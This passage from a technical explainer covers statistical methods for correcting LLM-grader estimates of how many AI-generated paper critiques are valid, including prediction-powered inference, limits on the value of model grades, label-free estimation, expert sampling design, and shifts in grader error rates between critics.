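On this sample, the grader accepts 61% of critiques and the experts accept 68%, so the grader's figure is 7 points too low. Adding 7 points to the grader's 62% gives a corrected share of 69%.

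The uncertainty has two sources. The average of the 2,000 model grades has a variance of 0.62 × 0.38/2,000, or about 0.0001. The grader and the experts disagree on 21 of the 100 labelled criticisms, so the estimate of the grader's error has a variance of (0.21 − 0.07²)/100, or about 0.0021. Together they give a standard error of 4.7 points. The experts' labels alone give 68%, also with a standard error of 4.7 points, so the model grades have not made the estimate more precise. This grader is wrong so often that its average error is as hard to estimate as the share of valid criticisms.

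The usual remedy is to take a weighted average of the two estimates. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, give the best weight for the corrected estimate as

λ = C/((1 + n/N) × V)

where C is the covariance between the grades and the labels, V is the variance of the grades, n is the number of labels and N is the number of unlabelled grades. In the example, λ is 0.125/(1.05 × 0.238), or about 0.5. The combined estimate is 68.5%, and its standard error falls to 3.9 points. Experts would have had to label about 140 criticisms to do as well without the grader.

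### The factor-of-two limit

More model grades would hardly have helped. Dorner and colleagues prove that the grades can multiply the value of the expert labels by at most

1/(1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between grades and labels. In the example ρ² is about 0.30, so even with unlimited grades 100 labels would be worth at most 143.

Their main theorem assumes that every item has a true yes-or-no score and a yes-or-no grade, that the labelled items are a random sample, that the evaluator uses no other information about the items, and that the estimate is right on average. If the grader agrees with the truth at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model is right, then ρ² can't exceed 0.5, and the grader can reduce the number of labels needed by at most half.

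To see why, suppose a critic makes 1,000 criticisms, of which 900 are valid, and a grader misjudges 100 of them. In the best case, the grader rejects all 100 invalid criticisms and 100 valid ones. Even then, only half of its rejections are right, because the grader makes as many mistakes as the critic. Here ρ² is 0.44, and the expert labels are worth 1.8 times their number. If the critic and grader were both right 99% of the time, the factor would still be just under 2.

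In experiments with multiple-choice questions and chat answers, the possible reduction in expert labels was often much smaller than the theorem allows. With yes-or-no grades, it exceeded a factor of two only when the best models of 2024 judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Those models are outdated, but the theorem doesn't depend on which models are used.

The theorem covers any yes-or-no score, including experts' marks of single criticisms as valid or invalid. The data behind PeerReview Bench come close to meeting the theorem's main condition. Scientists judged 86.2% of GPT-5.2's criticisms correct, and GPT-5.4 as grader agreed with the first scientist on correctness 82.0% of the time. If that agreement rate holds for GPT-5.2's criticisms, GPT-5.4's grades could help at most as much as doubling the number of scientists' labels.

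The limit is looser when the critic is wrong more often than the grader. If the grader makes ε times as many mistakes as the critic, the factor is at most 2/ε. In the worked example, the critic is wrong 30% of the time and the grader about 20%, so the limit is about 3, although the actual factor is 1.4. A grader with a good reference critique might be wrong 3% of the time. If it erred equally often on valid and invalid criticisms, each expert label would be worth about seven. This is a strong argument for spending expert time on references, at least where a complete reference is possible.

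Other features of critiques fit the theorem less well, because criticisms of the same paper aren't independent draws and many graders give a score on a scale. Dorner and colleagues extend the limit to such scores, but only for prediction-powered inference, not every unbiased method. Expert labels on a critic's criticisms can correct estimates of its precision but not of its recall.

### Assuming limits on the grader's errors

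An evaluator with too few labels to measure the grader's error rates may still be confident that they lie within certain limits. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (Chen, Rambachan and Tamer, 2026) works out what such limits imply. Suppose the grader accepts at least 80% of valid criticisms, rejects at least 80% of invalid ones, and accepts 62% of all criticisms. The true share of valid criticisms is highest, at 0.62/0.8 = 77.5%, if the grader accepts exactly 80% of the valid criticisms and none of the invalid ones. It is lowest, at (0.62 − 0.2)/0.8 = 52.5%, if the grader accepts every valid criticism and 20% of the invalid ones.

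This range is valid even if different graders' mistakes aren't independent, but the limits must be correct. If the evaluator wrongly assumed 90% instead of 80%, the range would be 57.8% to 68.9%, which excludes the true 70%. Chen and colleagues also prove that without outside evidence about accuracy, the true share could be anything from 0 to 100%, however many models grade each item. The models might accept valid and invalid criticisms in exactly the same patterns, and an evaluator couldn't detect this from the grades alone.

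Statistical tests that use such limits have the same weakness. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) warns that if the grader is worse than the assumed limit, the test may exceed its stated false-alarm rate.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) uses the expert labels themselves to set limits on the grader's error rates. In the worked example, the grader accepted 54 of 68 valid criticisms, so the paper's default method would limit its true-acceptance rate to roughly 73% to 84%. The method then finds the true share and error rates within those limits that together best fit all the labels and grades. On two real datasets, one of toxic comments and one of unsafe answers, this reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with existing methods. Setting separate limits for cases where the grader was more or less confident reduced it by up to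 about 30%, mostly when labels were scarce. If the mean squared error is inversely proportional to the number of labels, a 30% reduction is equivalent to having about 40% more labels.

The drawback is that the estimate may be biased. In the simplified version that Shen and colleagues analyse, which uses fixed error rates, wrong rates cause a bias that more data doesn't remove. When 70% of criticisms are valid, a small error in the true-acceptance rate biases the estimate 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, times as much as an equal error in the false-acceptance rate.

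### Doing without expert labels

With three graders, one can in principle estimate the true share from the grades alone. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, set out the conditions. The graders must all be better than chance, and for items of the same kind and the same true status, their mistakes must be independent. The covariance between two graders' grades is then

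v(1 − v) × J₁ × J₂

where J₁ and J₂ are their values of t − f. Three graders supply three such covariances and a similar three-way quantity, which is enough to solve for v and the three values of J. Two graders aren't enough.

The assumption that graders err independently is doubtful for language models, because their mistakes overlap. Three graders that make the same mistake agree with each other just as accurate graders would. In a simulation by Ameur and colleagues, the average error of the label-free estimate rose from 0.9 to 3.4 percentage points as the graders' mistakes became more dependent. When people labelled a random 10% of the items, the error stayed below 1 point at every level of dependence.

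A more modest aim is to discard bad graders before asking experts for help. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (DeShong, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) does this for a model that gives feedback to dental hygiene students. Three graders that run on local hardware and two commercial graders scored the feedback on seven criteria. A local grader passed a criterion if its agreement with the commercial graders was not detectably different from their agreement with each other. Two of the three local graders passed six of the seven criteria. This test assumes that the commercial graders are a sensible standard, and it is easier to pass with a small sample because differences are harder to detect. The screening did expose practical faults, such as feedback that broke off in the middle and accusations of invented content that only one grader made. But DeShong and colleagues say that graders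 can agree and still be wrong, and no expert had yet graded any of the feedback.

Evaluators can also try to remove a known bias, such as a preference for length. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) finds that this helps only if length isn't a sign of quality. On one set of answers where longer ones did rank higher, the method found 58% of the top-two answers before correcting for length and 52% after. Evaluators need expert labels to find out whether longer critiques are better.

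### Choosing what experts should label

If experts label only the criticisms that look doubtful, the results don't represent the critic's work. Suppose the first grader accepts 620 of 1,000 criticisms and rejects 380, and experts label 50 from each group. They find 45 valid among the accepted and 18 among the rejected, or 63% in all. Because this sample overrepresents the rejected group, the evaluator weights each group's valid rate by its share of the 1,000 criticisms. The corrected estimate is 0.62 × 0.90 + 0.38 × 0.36, or 69%, close to the true 70%.

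This correction works for any rule that selects criticisms for expert labeling at random, as long as each criticism has a known, nonzero probability of selection. The evaluator should sample most heavily from the criticisms whose validity is hardest to predict. Ameur and colleagues make the probability of selection proportional to √(m(1 − m)), where m is the estimated probability that the criticism is valid. A criticism with a 50% chance of being valid is then about 2.3 times as likely to be labeled as one with a 95% chance.

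The gain from such refinements can be small. In a simulation by Ameur and colleagues, labelling every item with the same probability gave a variance only 7.7% higher than the best possible allocation did. Using a first round of labels to find the difficult items reduced the excess to 7.6% with 20,000 items and to 1.8% with 500,000. Few studies of critiques have anywhere near that many criticisms, so a plain random sample will often be enough.

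How the labels are spread over different pieces of work may matter more. A grader that misreads a paper may misjudge every criticism of it, so an evaluator learns less from ten labels on one paper than from one label on each of ten papers. Ameur and colleagues simulated eight equally good systems on ten tasks from each of 40 software projects. Treating all the tasks as independent produced a false ranking difference 18.8% of the time, and treating each project as a unit reduced this to 3.5%.

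The evaluator should also decide in advance when to stop collecting labels. In another simulation, which recalculated an ordinary 95% interval after every item, all the intervals contained the true value in only 53.5% of runs. Someone who keeps collecting labels until the interval puts one critic ahead will often be misled. Some intervals remain valid under constant checking, but they are wider.

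### New critics need new labels

Reusing error rates would save the most expert time, but a grader's error rates depend on whose work it grades. Suppose a new critic also makes 70% valid criticisms but writes in a more technical style, and the grader accepts half of its invalid criticisms instead of 20%. The observed share is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.5, or 71%, and correcting it with the old rates gives 85%. A better critic with 80% valid criticisms, to which the old rates do apply, would get a corrected share of 80% and rank lower. If t* and f* are the grader's rates for the new critic, the error is

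(v(t* − t) + (1 − v)(f* − f))/(t − f)

The small denominator of a poor grader thus also magnifies any change in its error rates.

Fiedler shows how severe this problem can be with real data. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered biology questions, and Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher. The grader, Mistral Large, was much worse at judging Gemma's answers, with a t − f of 0.09 compared with 0.38 for Qwen's.

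| Method | Gemma's estimated lead, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| The same error rates for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to 52.8 |
| Prediction-powered inference, separate labels | 14.9 | 5.9 to 23.7 |

Correcting with shared error rates made the result worse and put the wrong model far ahead. Prediction-powered inference identified the better model, but even its interval missed the true value. Fiedler concludes that with a grader this poor, one should doubt every estimate. Checking whether two models have similar error rates requires labels for both, which uses up much of the saving, and the check isn't conclusive. On mathematics questions, the difference in t − f wasn't statistically significant, but the shared correction showed a clear difference between two almost equally accurate models.

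The correction formula fails if a critic has already used the grader to filter its own criticisms and the grader repeats its earlier decisions. The grader then accepts all the remaining criticisms, so its acceptance rates for valid and invalid criticisms are both 100%, whatever they were for earlier critics. Prediction-powered inference still works, but only because it then relies on the new expert labels.

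### When the experts can't tell

All these methods correct the grader towards the experts' labels, but experts sometimes disagree, and may be wrong even when they agree. Suppose 70% of a critic's criticisms are valid, and the experts accept all of these but also 40% of the invalid ones, because they can't refute them. The corrected estimate of the valid share will then approach 82% (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.4) instead of 70%, and adding expert labels will only narrow the confidence interval around the wrong figure.

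Experts should therefore be free to answer that they don't know. If they find 56 of 100 criticisms valid and 24 invalid and can't decide about 20, the share of valid criticisms in the sample is between 56% and 76%. Dropping the undecided cases would give 70% and hide the fact that one criticism in five is unresolved. The undecided criticisms are probably more difficult, so there is no reason to expect 70% of them to be valid too. Ameur and colleagues give an example in which nobody had measured the grader's accuracy on the kind of case that made up a fifth of the total. Allowing for those cases gave a range of 44.5% to 64.5%, which contained the true value of 52.5%. Extrapolating from the other cases gave 43.1%, which was outside that range.

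Evaluators can also test the grader without expert labels by using work whose faults they know for certain, such as texts with planted errors or proofs that a computer has verified. But the error rates measured on this work apply to the undecided criticisms only if both are equally difficult for the grader, which is hard to check without labels for those criticisms.
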